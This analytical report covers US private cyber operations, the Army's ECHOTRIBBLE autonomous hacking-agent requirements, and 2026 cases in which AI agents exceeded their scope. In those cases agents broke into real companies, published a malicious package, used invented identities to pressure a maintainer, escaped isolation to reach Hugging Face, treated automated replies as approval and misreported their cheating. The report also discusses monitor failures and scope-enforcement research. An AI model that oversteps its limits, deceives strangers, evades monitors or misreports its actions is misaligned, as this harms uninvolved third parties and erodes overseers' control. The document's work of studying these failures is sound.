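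Cooper and Chertoff think the bar on Critical Outcomes is probably meant to keep private operations from setting off a larger conflict with a foreign adversary. It only partly does this, because a foreign government may retaliate when an American company breaks into its proxy's servers, even if the intrusion hurts nobody. PPD-20 addressed the risk of retaliation, but the public definition of Critical Outcomes does not. An Aspen Digital commentary adds that private retaliation gives adversaries license to keep doing the same. It compares the program to letters of marque, the old commissions that let private ships attack a state's enemies, which also combined a license, rules and a bond.

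There is little evidence so far that other states are following the US example. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilizing civilian resources for defense 16 days after the memorandum. A national law normally takes much longer than that to prepare, so the memorandum is unlikely to have caused the revision.

### The missing procedures and AI agents

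The executive directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish the operating procedures. There appears to be no public text of the procedures and no report that the directors finished them. The procedures may exist anyway, because the memorandum does not require publication and parts of them must follow the classified annex.

The program was evidently at an early stage when the deadline passed. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved payment and protections for companies. A week later, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still described the program as one that the center had recently been ordered to build.

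The same center did open a unit with private partners in November, the Threat Disruption Center, but its work requires no permission to hack. The companies pause victims' payments, take down malicious domains and ban scammers' accounts under their own terms of service (Help Net Security, *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash*, 2026).

It is therefore unknown whether the procedures mention AI agents. The memorandum does not mention AI. It refers to automation only once, directing the center to use it to "streamline Program elements", which suggests paperwork more than intrusions, and the directors must still review every package. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, released a separate cyber strategy in September that provides for AI agents "subject to human review and legal controls", according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. That phrase does not specify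 whether a person reviews each action or only the plan.

The public text doesn't forbid a company to use an agent, either. The directors approve a package, and the clause on written approval doesn't clearly require a new decision for each machine the agent passes through. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its parameters or human oversight would by definition be operating outside government supervision, and could expose the company to significant liability. The company therefore has good reason to supervise the agent closely. It would also need a way to learn in time that the agent had gone beyond what was approved, because the duty to stop applies to what a company "discovers", and an agent may record an American address in a log that nobody reads until the operation is over.

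## US Army plans for AI agents in offensive operations

In July 2026, a month before the White House opened cyber operations to private companies, the US Army asked industry for an AI agent that could move through an adversary's network and disable targets largely on its own. The project, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, belongs to Army Cyber Command, and no working tool is known to exist. Sam Biddle of The Intercept, an American news site, disclosed the project on 19 October, a week after the command's head said that a person still checks all the work its agents do.

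### What the Army asked for

ECHOTRIBBLE's official name is the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command and its technology center, ArCTIC, set the requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. A nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), is the go-between with the companies. CFIC has existed since December 2020, and its mission includes "delivering cyberspace effects" and helping to defend the Pentagon's networks, according to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*.

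Companies saw a presentation about the project on 24 June. On 16 July a notice on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting site, invited them to submit technical papers. The fullest summary of the requirements, drawn from these documents and CFIC's project page, is in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. The agent should:

- find its way through a network by itself, and identify and neutralize threats or targets
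- work in cloud systems, in contested networks, and in air-gapped ones, which have no connection to the outside
- copy itself to other devices on the same network
- report to the Army as little as possible, and conceal whatever it does transmit
- delete itself when it has finished, preferably before the victim notices it.

CFIC adds on its page that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight." A question-and-answer document for contractors lists offensive missions as the program's main purpose. In that document, "neutralizing" a target includes disabling it, temporarily or permanently, and deleting it.

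These are product specifications and do not authorize anyone to use the agent. Officers could buy an agent that can work unsupervised and still order their staff to supervise it. But the design determines which orders an agent can follow. For example, an agent inside an air-gapped network can't follow an order to stop and ask for instructions if it has no way to contact its operators.

The Army is still choosing a supplier for the project. Companies submitted 65 papers, and the Army narrowed them to five and held a virtual assessment event from 6 to 8 October. Funding and a prototype contract come next, according to Tom's Hardware. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, citing the news site Gizmodo, reports that the organizers selected one candidate on 8 October, a selection the other accounts do not mention.

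Tom's Hardware describes the documents as leaked, while KultureGeek and the Polish site Geekweek, in *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów*, write that CFIC had made documents on the project public. Both accounts may be right, since anyone could view the project page and the slides were for vendors. Either way, the Army evidently did not treat its demand for minimal oversight as a secret.

The demand fits wider policy. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The Pentagon's January AI strategy includes a project to develop agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

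### What a trigger specifies

In public accounts of ECHOTRIBBLE, the main limit on an agent is the trigger. Help Net Security reports that operators can give an agent initial triggers that set what and where to attack. Tom's Hardware describes the triggers as "predefined" and says they are meant to help agents distinguish targets precisely. Neither explains what a trigger consists of. It could be an entry from a target list, or a condition that the agent checks on each machine it reaches, such as whether a certain program is installed.

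A trigger may be as exact as an address or as loose as the broadest Canadian authorization. The word "trigger" suggests a rule, because ordinary software can only test for a definite fact. But operators can also instruct an AI agent in plain language. They could give it the trigger "any server that supports the enemy's drone operations", which is a standard, because the agent would have to judge what counts as support.

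In the invented example, State A could set the trigger to the command server's address in country C. That address identifies the target, although the physical machine there also serves 40 other customers. The trigger doesn't determine whether the agent may take over the household router in country B, what it may change on the hosting company's console, or what it should do when it finds the clinic.

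In the published descriptions, "where" could mean either the target's location or the boundary of a network that the agent must not leave. Only a boundary would limit the agent's path, because an agent given just a location could take any route to it. Reviewers could test whether the software enforces a boundary.

The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, shows why the difference matters. It caused its physical effect only when it found industrial controllers with a particular configuration. That condition didn't limit where the program spread, and it copied itself to unrelated computers in many countries.

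In a harder case from the presentation to vendors, someone loads ECHOTRIBBLE onto a laptop, and it finds other possible targets on the same network, then produces copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop computer and a Windows PC. The operators may not have known that the iPad existed, so their trigger must describe a class of devices. A trigger that covers every device on the network is easy to check, but it includes a visitor's tablet. Limiting the trigger to devices used by the enemy's staff would exclude the tablet, but the agent would then have to work out who uses each device.

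A more complete order would set separate conditions for entering a system and for disabling it. State A could list the kinds of system the agent may pass through, forbid changes to anything else on the way, and keep the trigger for disabling the target. The agent would sometimes fail because no permitted route existed. In its public requirements, the Army asks for an agent that navigates by itself, which suggests letting the agent choose its route.

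The definition of "neutralize" allows either disabling a server for 72 hours or deleting it, and some states would treat only deletion as an attack. If an agent can do both, the order also needs to specify which one the commander approved.

### What happens if the agent rarely reports

The Army has a practical reason to want few reports from an agent, since each transmission gives defenders another chance to notice it. But the Defense Department needs information from operations to write the notices and yearly reports it must give Congress. If an agent chooses its own route, reports almost nothing and then deletes itself, the Army may not have enough information for those notices and reports.

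By contrast, the Army's solicitation for IRON, a planned set of agents to defend its own networks, requires a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, according to DefenseScoop. Defenders can keep such records because they own the machines and have no need to hide. The Army could therefore end up with poorer records of what its agents do on other people's computers than of what they do on its own.

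Self-deletion is useful to anyone writing an authorization because an agent that deletes itself at a fixed time stays within the authorized period without having to make a judgment. It also leaves no tool behind for someone else to find and reuse. But the time limit has to work on every copy, including one on a tablet that was switched off when the time ran out.

The agent's response to unforeseen situations also matters when it cannot ask for instructions. The order could tell it to stop and delete itself, which would protect third parties but cause some missions to fail, or to continue unless it recognizes a listed danger. The public accounts describe what an agent should do after it succeeds, but not which of these it should do when in doubt.

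### The agents that people still check

Army Cyber Command already works with less ambitious agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who develop and train them, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Each agent has a work role, the military term for a defined job with its own training. The standards for agents resemble those for personnel, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*.

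The first roles included data engineers and exploitation analysts, who study how to gain and use access to a network. The task force has since mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, modeled on the units that defend military networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said the command applies agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", but he gave no example of an attack (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*).

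"We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," Eubank said in August, in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. On 12 October he said that all work was still "safeguarded" with a human in the loop. A governance board decides whether an agent may go on to perform a given task unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

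This arrangement resembles delegation to a lower official, who receives more power as superiors come to trust the official's judgment. It usefully ties an agent's freedom to a particular task and to the agent's performance. The criteria matter a great deal, but the command has not published them. A board could require thousands of successful trials or only a good impression over a few weeks.

Human supervisors also have to keep up with the agents. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, and that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. At that rate, an agent produces about three months' worth of an officer's work between checks. People can review a sample of this work or look for warning signs, but they can hardly redo it. During an intrusion, a daily check could also come long after the damage was done.

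Eubank expects to loosen the limits on the agents. "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" he asked in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's tight framework for this.

The clean record is encouraging but limited evidence for an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE. The task force ran its agents in an isolated test environment before letting them work in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Nearly every machine an agent encounters there belongs to the department, so it seldom has to decide whether someone else's router is off limits, and people check its work before it moves on. Eubank did not say how many tasks the agents performed, so outsiders cannot tell how many opportunities they had to exceed their limits.

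Eubank's statements and the ECHOTRIBBLE requirements are hard to reconcile as a plan. They don't contradict each other, because he was describing current work and CFIC was describing a future tool. But when he said in August that no agent assumed risk by itself, his command had already been asking companies for a month to build one that needed hardly any oversight. If the board does widen autonomy task by task, an offensive agent should start under close supervision too, and the requirement for minimal reporting would make that difficult.

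The Army is more hesitant about using agents for defense. Under Project Griffin, it wants agents that respond to attacks on its networks before a person can. It received 108 submissions and planned to award two contracts in mid-October. But officials were still working out which actions the agents would be allowed to take, and Eubank said the question was whether people were ready to let an agent "actually take action". A defensive agent's mistake could disable an Army computer, which the Army can repair, whereas an offensive agent's mistake may harm someone who never learns whom to ask for help.

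Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, argued on the same panel in October that adversaries will use AI whatever the United States does, and that "potential fears" should not keep the Army from adopting it. That is a good reason to develop fast defenses but a weaker reason to let an attacking agent choose its own route, because the number of attacks on American networks doesn't show that less supervised American attacks would reduce that number.

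### The written policies

Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's best-known policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't cover ECHOTRIBBLE. The January 2023 edition expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The weapons it does cover must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and senior officials must approve certain kinds before development and again before troops receive them.

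One of the directive's requirements would have suited this problem. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. An agent in an air-gapped network couldn't get that input, so it would have to stop when it met an unforeseen obstacle. The Army could write the same requirement into an ECHOTRIBBLE contract or an operational order, but the directive doesn't oblige it to.

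Other law and policy still apply despite the exclusion. The law of armed conflict applies to the agent's actions, and a state remains responsible for them. An operation also needs an authorization under the President's delegations, a review of collateral effects, and rules of engagement. Tom's Hardware writes that Army Cyber Command and ArCTIC dictate ECHOTRIBBLE's rules of engagement. During development, these are probably limits that companies must build into the product, since the rules for a real operation would come through the chain of command with its orders.

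This framework also includes two newer documents. According to Bloomberg, the military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which governs how a target gets onto an approved list, in April 2026. In June the President issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Neither is an order for a particular operation, so a commander would still have to specify which systems an agent may pass through.

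### Civilian networks on the way

The outside experts who spoke to Biddle worried most about the route an agent would take to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security company Abundant, said, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He imagined an adversary operating from inside an American water utility, and an agent taking the utility down on its way to the target.

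In that case the operation would harm Americans even if the trigger were perfectly accurate. Excluding networks in the United States would help if the agent can tell where it is, but a rented cloud server can make that unclear. The exclusion would also not protect a utility in another country. The danger is smaller when operators place the agent directly in a closed military network, as they might with the laptop in the presentation. The Army wants one tool for both closed networks and the cloud, so a review that approves it for closed networks should not count as approval for the cloud.

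William Marcellino, who studies military uses of AI at the RAND Corporation, doubted that an agent would recognize a bad idea. He said the military trusts a 19-year-old Marine with live ammunition partly because the Marine knows enough about the world to think, "Yeah, I probably shouldn't do that." He found this lacking in current public AI technology. An agent trained for one of the Army's work roles, such as analyst, may therefore do the job well but not notice when it should stop. The concern is more than theoretical because companies' agents broke into outside organizations earlier in the year, though those agents were not built to the Army's specifications.

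David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it is extremely dangerous to build autonomous systems to "neutralize threats", given the known limitations of current methods for developing AI, Geekweek reports. Anderson's worry could lead the Army to set better limits on the route, but Krueger's would remain even if the Army wrote those limits well, because the agent might not keep to them.

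In April 2026 an official at US Cyber Command claimed that existing rules cover the danger to civilian systems. This is largely right as a statement about legal duties, since a commander who uses an agent still has a duty to spare civilians. But the rules protect a water utility, for example, only if someone knows that it is in the operation's path. Planners normally identify such systems before the operation, and operators learn more as it proceeds. With ECHOTRIBBLE, planners would know less about the route and operators would receive less information during the operation.

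Army Cyber Command has not explained how it would make up for this. It did not respond when Biddle asked how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

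## AI agents that exceeded their assigned limits in 2026

Army Cyber Command says that none of its agents have exceeded their assigned limits, but it has published very little that would let outsiders check. Much more is public about commercial AI models. In 2026, their developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, described several cases in which agents attacked systems they had no permission to access.

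Most of these cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers ask an agent to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Testers usually switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking, to measure everything the model can do. A military would presumably want those filters off as well.

An agent may exceed a limit because nobody stated it, someone stated it wrongly, or the testers stated it but set up no technical barrier to enforce it. It may also cross a clear limit, in which case better wording would not have helped.

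### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how three Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The tests used practice networks built by the outside testing firm Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

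- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs it broke into the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python, so that the fictional company's machines would install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
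- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others online and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. An order to stop when in doubt would not have helped much, because the agent apparently had no working way to stop.

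Nobody noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected nothing, and the January case became known only in August.

OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case from Irregular's tests. Its model, too, had been told that it had no internet access, and it attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular discovered the incident and notified OpenAI on 29 July. Models from two companies made the same mistake, which suggests that the test setup was a major cause.

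### How much the false statement explains

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the training meant to give a model the intended aims and restraints. It said the models had, "arguably reasonably", believed the real internet was part of the exercise. Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and were reckless about possible harm.

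The evidence is most detailed for Mythos 5. In the reasoning it wrote while working, the model clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same material one piece at a time, the copies attributed 79% of it to real systems. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the signs, but mostly failed to do so once it was committed to its plan.

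The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed what it saw. When it saw stronger signs of a real network, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, regardless of the evidence. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

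These percentages are approximate, since other AI models graded the results and each rerun started from a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving. The differences between conditions are more reliable, and they suggest that the false statement about the internet explains how Mythos 5 started misbehaving but not why it continued.

Opus 4.7 is a more useful comparison for military purposes. In all four runs, it recognized that the company was real but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A military agent would expect its targets to be real, so it would need to pay attention to whether an attack is authorized rather than whether a target is real. The internal research model's decision to stop is less encouraging than it first looked, because it continued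 the attack in most reruns.

### AISI's test with the internet open

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two practice networks in July 2026, using seven models with the classifiers off. AISI connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

According to OpenAI, AISI listed the practice networks that were in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. It did not tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI intended them to attack only the practice networks, but it left them to infer that systems it had not named were also off limits.

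In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it saw as a possible route into the practice network. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. Much like the household in country B in the hypothetical example, the maintainer was an uninvolved third party who happened to be on the agent's route.

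One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
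|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had not forbidden social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be told. A professional tester would know without being told that an exercise does not permit deceiving strangers, but AISI's assumption that its agents would know this too was wrong for Mythos 5.

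A mistake in the task instructions also contributed, leading the agent in some runs to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents took unsanctioned actions even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and continued until 28 July because AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

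In its technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, AISI calls it "uncertain" whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. AISI published a further investigation of Mythos 5's behavior on 23 October.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but its agents broke out and got into Hugging Face's live infrastructure.

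OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring software worked.

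The OpenAI case differs from the Anthropic cases in two ways that matter for authorizations. OpenAI's agents got through a barrier meant to contain them, while the Claude models used a connection that was open by mistake. Each Claude model also worked alone, so a commander who had approved one would at least have known how many agents were involved.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI used what it had learned in July to design a test that could not hurt anyone. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, AISI gave it hacking tasks with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. The outside world was also simulated. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts and then proposed attacking targets outside the evaluation.

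Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The attacked software was outside the scope of the test.

AISI then changed the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This is the clearest published case of an agent crossing a limit that its instructions had clearly set, but the account doesn't include how often it happened. The 29.2% figure apparently applies to the earlier instructions, rather than to how often Astra disobeys a clear order.

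Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human operator who got the same reply from a superior might also feel authorized, so the wording of the reply is partly at fault. But an automatic reply that is the same for every request isn't approval, and an agent that suspects it has received one has reason to wait for a person to answer.

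According to Punto Informatico, Astra's justifications were that the attack was not dangerous or that nothing prohibited it. The second claim is at least arguable under vague instructions, but it was false once AISI had limited the scope to listed systems.

OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope, citing a large simulation based on internal work with Codex, its coding tool. This need not contradict AISI's result, since a model may keep to its limits more often in ordinary programming and less often in a hard hacking task with the filters off. AISI's result is more relevant to offensive operations.

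### Experiments on keeping to a written scope

Companies have long hired penetration testers to attack their systems within a scope that both sides agree to in writing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that traditional penetration-testing tools have a fixed set of actions, and that the operator limits their impact by configuring the targets. This configuration enforced much of the scope. An AI agent chooses its own actions, so someone has to measure whether it stays within the scope.

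The broadest measurement is in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks each have a defined scope and rules, and AISI counted it as cheating when a model left the scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal. Another AI model read the full record of each run and flagged violations. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against violations people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some violations, AISI treats the results as minimum figures.

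Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods have a large influence. This gives some hope that developers can reduce cheating.

The category is broader than a military lawyer would want. It includes both searching the internet for a published solution, which spoils a test but harms nobody, and attacking systems that are not the target. The 12.6% therefore does not measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacks third parties.

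AISI found that the models, when asked afterwards, did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some had considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. A duty to report any action beyond the assigned limits, like the one in the US memorandum of August 2026, would be unreliable if it depended on the agent's own account.

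Anthropic ran two experiments that isolate particular causes. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the stated scope, so the model had to either fail or break the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was.

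In the other experiment, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
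| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Three turns is very short compared with the original run, which had nearly 1,900 actions. An order read once at the start of a long operation might influence an agent much less than the same words read just before a risky step. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the model was already well into its attack when the reminder came, and a scope stated at the outset might have kept it from starting. However, Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it examined closely.

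### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Limit in the instructions | Technical barrier | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | No scope; false statement that there was no internet | Missing by mistake | Never stated, and a relevant fact stated wrongly |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | False statement that there was no internet | Missing by mistake | Stated wrongly |
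| AISI's July runs | In-scope networks and some excluded systems; nothing on internet use | None around the internet, by choice | Partly never stated, partly stated but not enforced |
| Hugging Face | No verdict | Isolation, which failed | A technical limit that the agents broke |
| Astra, original instructions | No verdict on how clear they were | Simulated internet within reach | No verdict |
| Astra, rewritten instructions | Only listed, local systems | Simulated internet within reach | Stated clearly and crossed |
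| Anthropic's task with no permitted solution | A stated scope | Out-of-scope solution within reach | Stated and crossed, under heavy pressure |

The categories overlap, since an agent can only cross a clearly stated limit if no barrier stops it. AISI's July test is the hardest to classify because the instructions did not establish how much contact the agents could have with systems outside the listed networks. Some contact was evidently allowed, since AISI had given the agents internet access and any use of it meant contacting unlisted systems. If the list is instead read as excluding everything else, the agents disobeyed. On any reasonable reading, deceiving a maintainer went well beyond downloading tools. It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits by registering an account with an outside service.

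In the Hugging Face case, the agents overcame their isolation, which was itself a limit. Neither Anthropic nor Help Net Security gives the exact wording of the agents' instructions, so it is unclear whether they also disobeyed one. Help Net Security also mentions a later incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. The Australian prime minister confirmed the intrusion, but that does not establish what the agent had been told to do, so it is again unclear whether it disobeyed an instruction.

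Most of the real break-ins therefore do not show an agent ignoring a clear written scope. The best evidence of agents doing so comes from simulations, where the agent may have suspected that nothing was at stake.

Technical barriers need testing as much as agents do, because setup errors keep recurring. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a later test with internet access turned off, but a misconfiguration still let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

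Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Those that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

### The chance of a violation over several runs

An agent's violation rate per run understates the risk of using it repeatedly. If each run has the same probability *p* of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten runs, that chance is about 97% at Astra's rate of 29.2% (1 − 0.708¹⁰) and about 48% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% (1 − 0.937¹⁰).

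Treating the runs as independent is a strong assumption. If about 29% of tasks always provoked an attack and the others never did, the average rate would still be about 29%. But ten runs of one randomly chosen task would produce an attack only about 29% of the time, because either all ten runs would produce one or none would. In AISI's July test, the runs also influenced one another, since agents reused what others had left behind. However, the 29.2% counts only completed supply-chain attacks, so the rate for all violations may be higher.

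A short record without violations is weak evidence that a model will stay within its limits. The five models without violations in AISI's July test had 44 runs in total. By the same formula, even if their true violation rate had been 6.6%, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no violations in that many runs. At that rate, ten operations would have about an even chance of producing at least one violation.

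### Why the rates do not carry over to military use

Published violation rates vary enormously with the situation. Anthropic's July review found violations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about four out of five runs of a task with no permitted solution, where it had to either break the rules or fail. Many of the 141,006 runs probably had no internet connection, so the low figure understates how often agents commit violations when they have the opportunity. The rate in a military operation could fall almost anywhere between the two, depending on how often the agent has no permitted way to complete its task.

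Some differences should make military agents safer. A state can train an agent for its own purposes, give it a more complete order than a test prompt, and tell it truthfully that the systems are real. It can also keep a person available to answer requests for permission, at least where the agent can communicate, though the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE requirements make this safeguard doubtful.

Other differences between tests and military operations suggest a greater risk. Mythos 5 stopped when researchers told it unambiguously that a host was live, but a military agent would be told this about every target, so it could not serve as a warning. Defenders of military targets may also plant false evidence to lure an agent into the wrong network. A violation that hardly matters in a test, such as changing the settings on a stranger's router, may breach a neutral country's sovereignty in a military operation.

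A military could test its own agent with its own orders, on a practice network that includes routers, hosting companies and clinics belonging to fictitious third parties. The test would still have what AISI considers the main limitation of its Astra results, which is that an agent may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation.

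## How the limits compare when an AI agent chooses the path

A military has to write orders before it can test an agent against them. The American, Canadian and Dutch texts contain six types of clause that a drafter could borrow, and these types differ greatly in how much they leave the operator to work out.

### What each type of clause requires

| Type of clause | What someone must know | Who judges | Could software check it before the agent acts? |
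|---|---|---|---|
| List of targets, as in Glowing Symphony | Whether this account or address is on the list, and whether the enemy still uses it | Officials when they approve the list, operators when they match an entry | Yes for the match, no for who uses it now |
| Ceiling on effects, such as the 2026 bar on Critical Outcomes | What a command will do, and who depends on the system | The approving official, from an estimate | Partly: it can block deletions and restarts, but cannot foresee an injury |
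| Standard, such as "likely" or "proportionate" | How probable the harm is, and how much harm the aim justifies | A minister, director or commander, and then whoever is at the keyboard | No, though it can supply an estimate |
| Implied power, such as transit or steps "in aid of" the operation | Whether the step is needed, and what it changes | Mostly the operator | Only if drafters replace it with a list of permitted changes |
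| Duty to stop and report | Whether the operation has passed a limit | Whoever discovers it | Yes, if the limit is a fact that software can detect |
| Procedure for adding systems, as in the Dutch temporary act | Who uses the new system, and how it relates to an approved one | The intelligence service, under a supervisor | Partly: the expiry date and the presence of a record, but not whether the evidence is true |

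A firewall can enforce a target list even if the agent ignores it, because a program can compare an address with a list without understanding the operation. *ATOBench* (2026), which tests how hacking agents cope with false evidence from a target, has a target clause that limits the agent to "the declared origin and paths under it", meaning one web address and its pages, unless the instructions expressly widen the scope.

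Exceptions make a list harder to apply. A company might open all its web addresses to testers except the one it uses for unfinished software, and the agent may find an address whose name resembles the excluded one. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a separate model that classifies each newly found system as inside or outside the written scope and gives a probability. A person decides the doubtful cases, such as one rated at 0.55. The main claimed advantage is that the same system and scope always produce the same answer. That makes the check predictable, but a model that misapplies a clause will also repeat the error every time.

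Checks on single actions can also miss violations that arise from a sequence of actions. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies checks that run before each of an agent's actions, notes that no mechanical test can establish whether a whole sequence meets an engagement's requirements. For example, forty login attempts might each be permissible but together lock the hosting company's staff out of their console. Checking only the outcome doesn't work either, because an agent can leave its scope and still fail at its task, as *ScopeBench* (2026) points out. Someone therefore has to read the full record. When no permitted path led to the goal, agents in that benchmark crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

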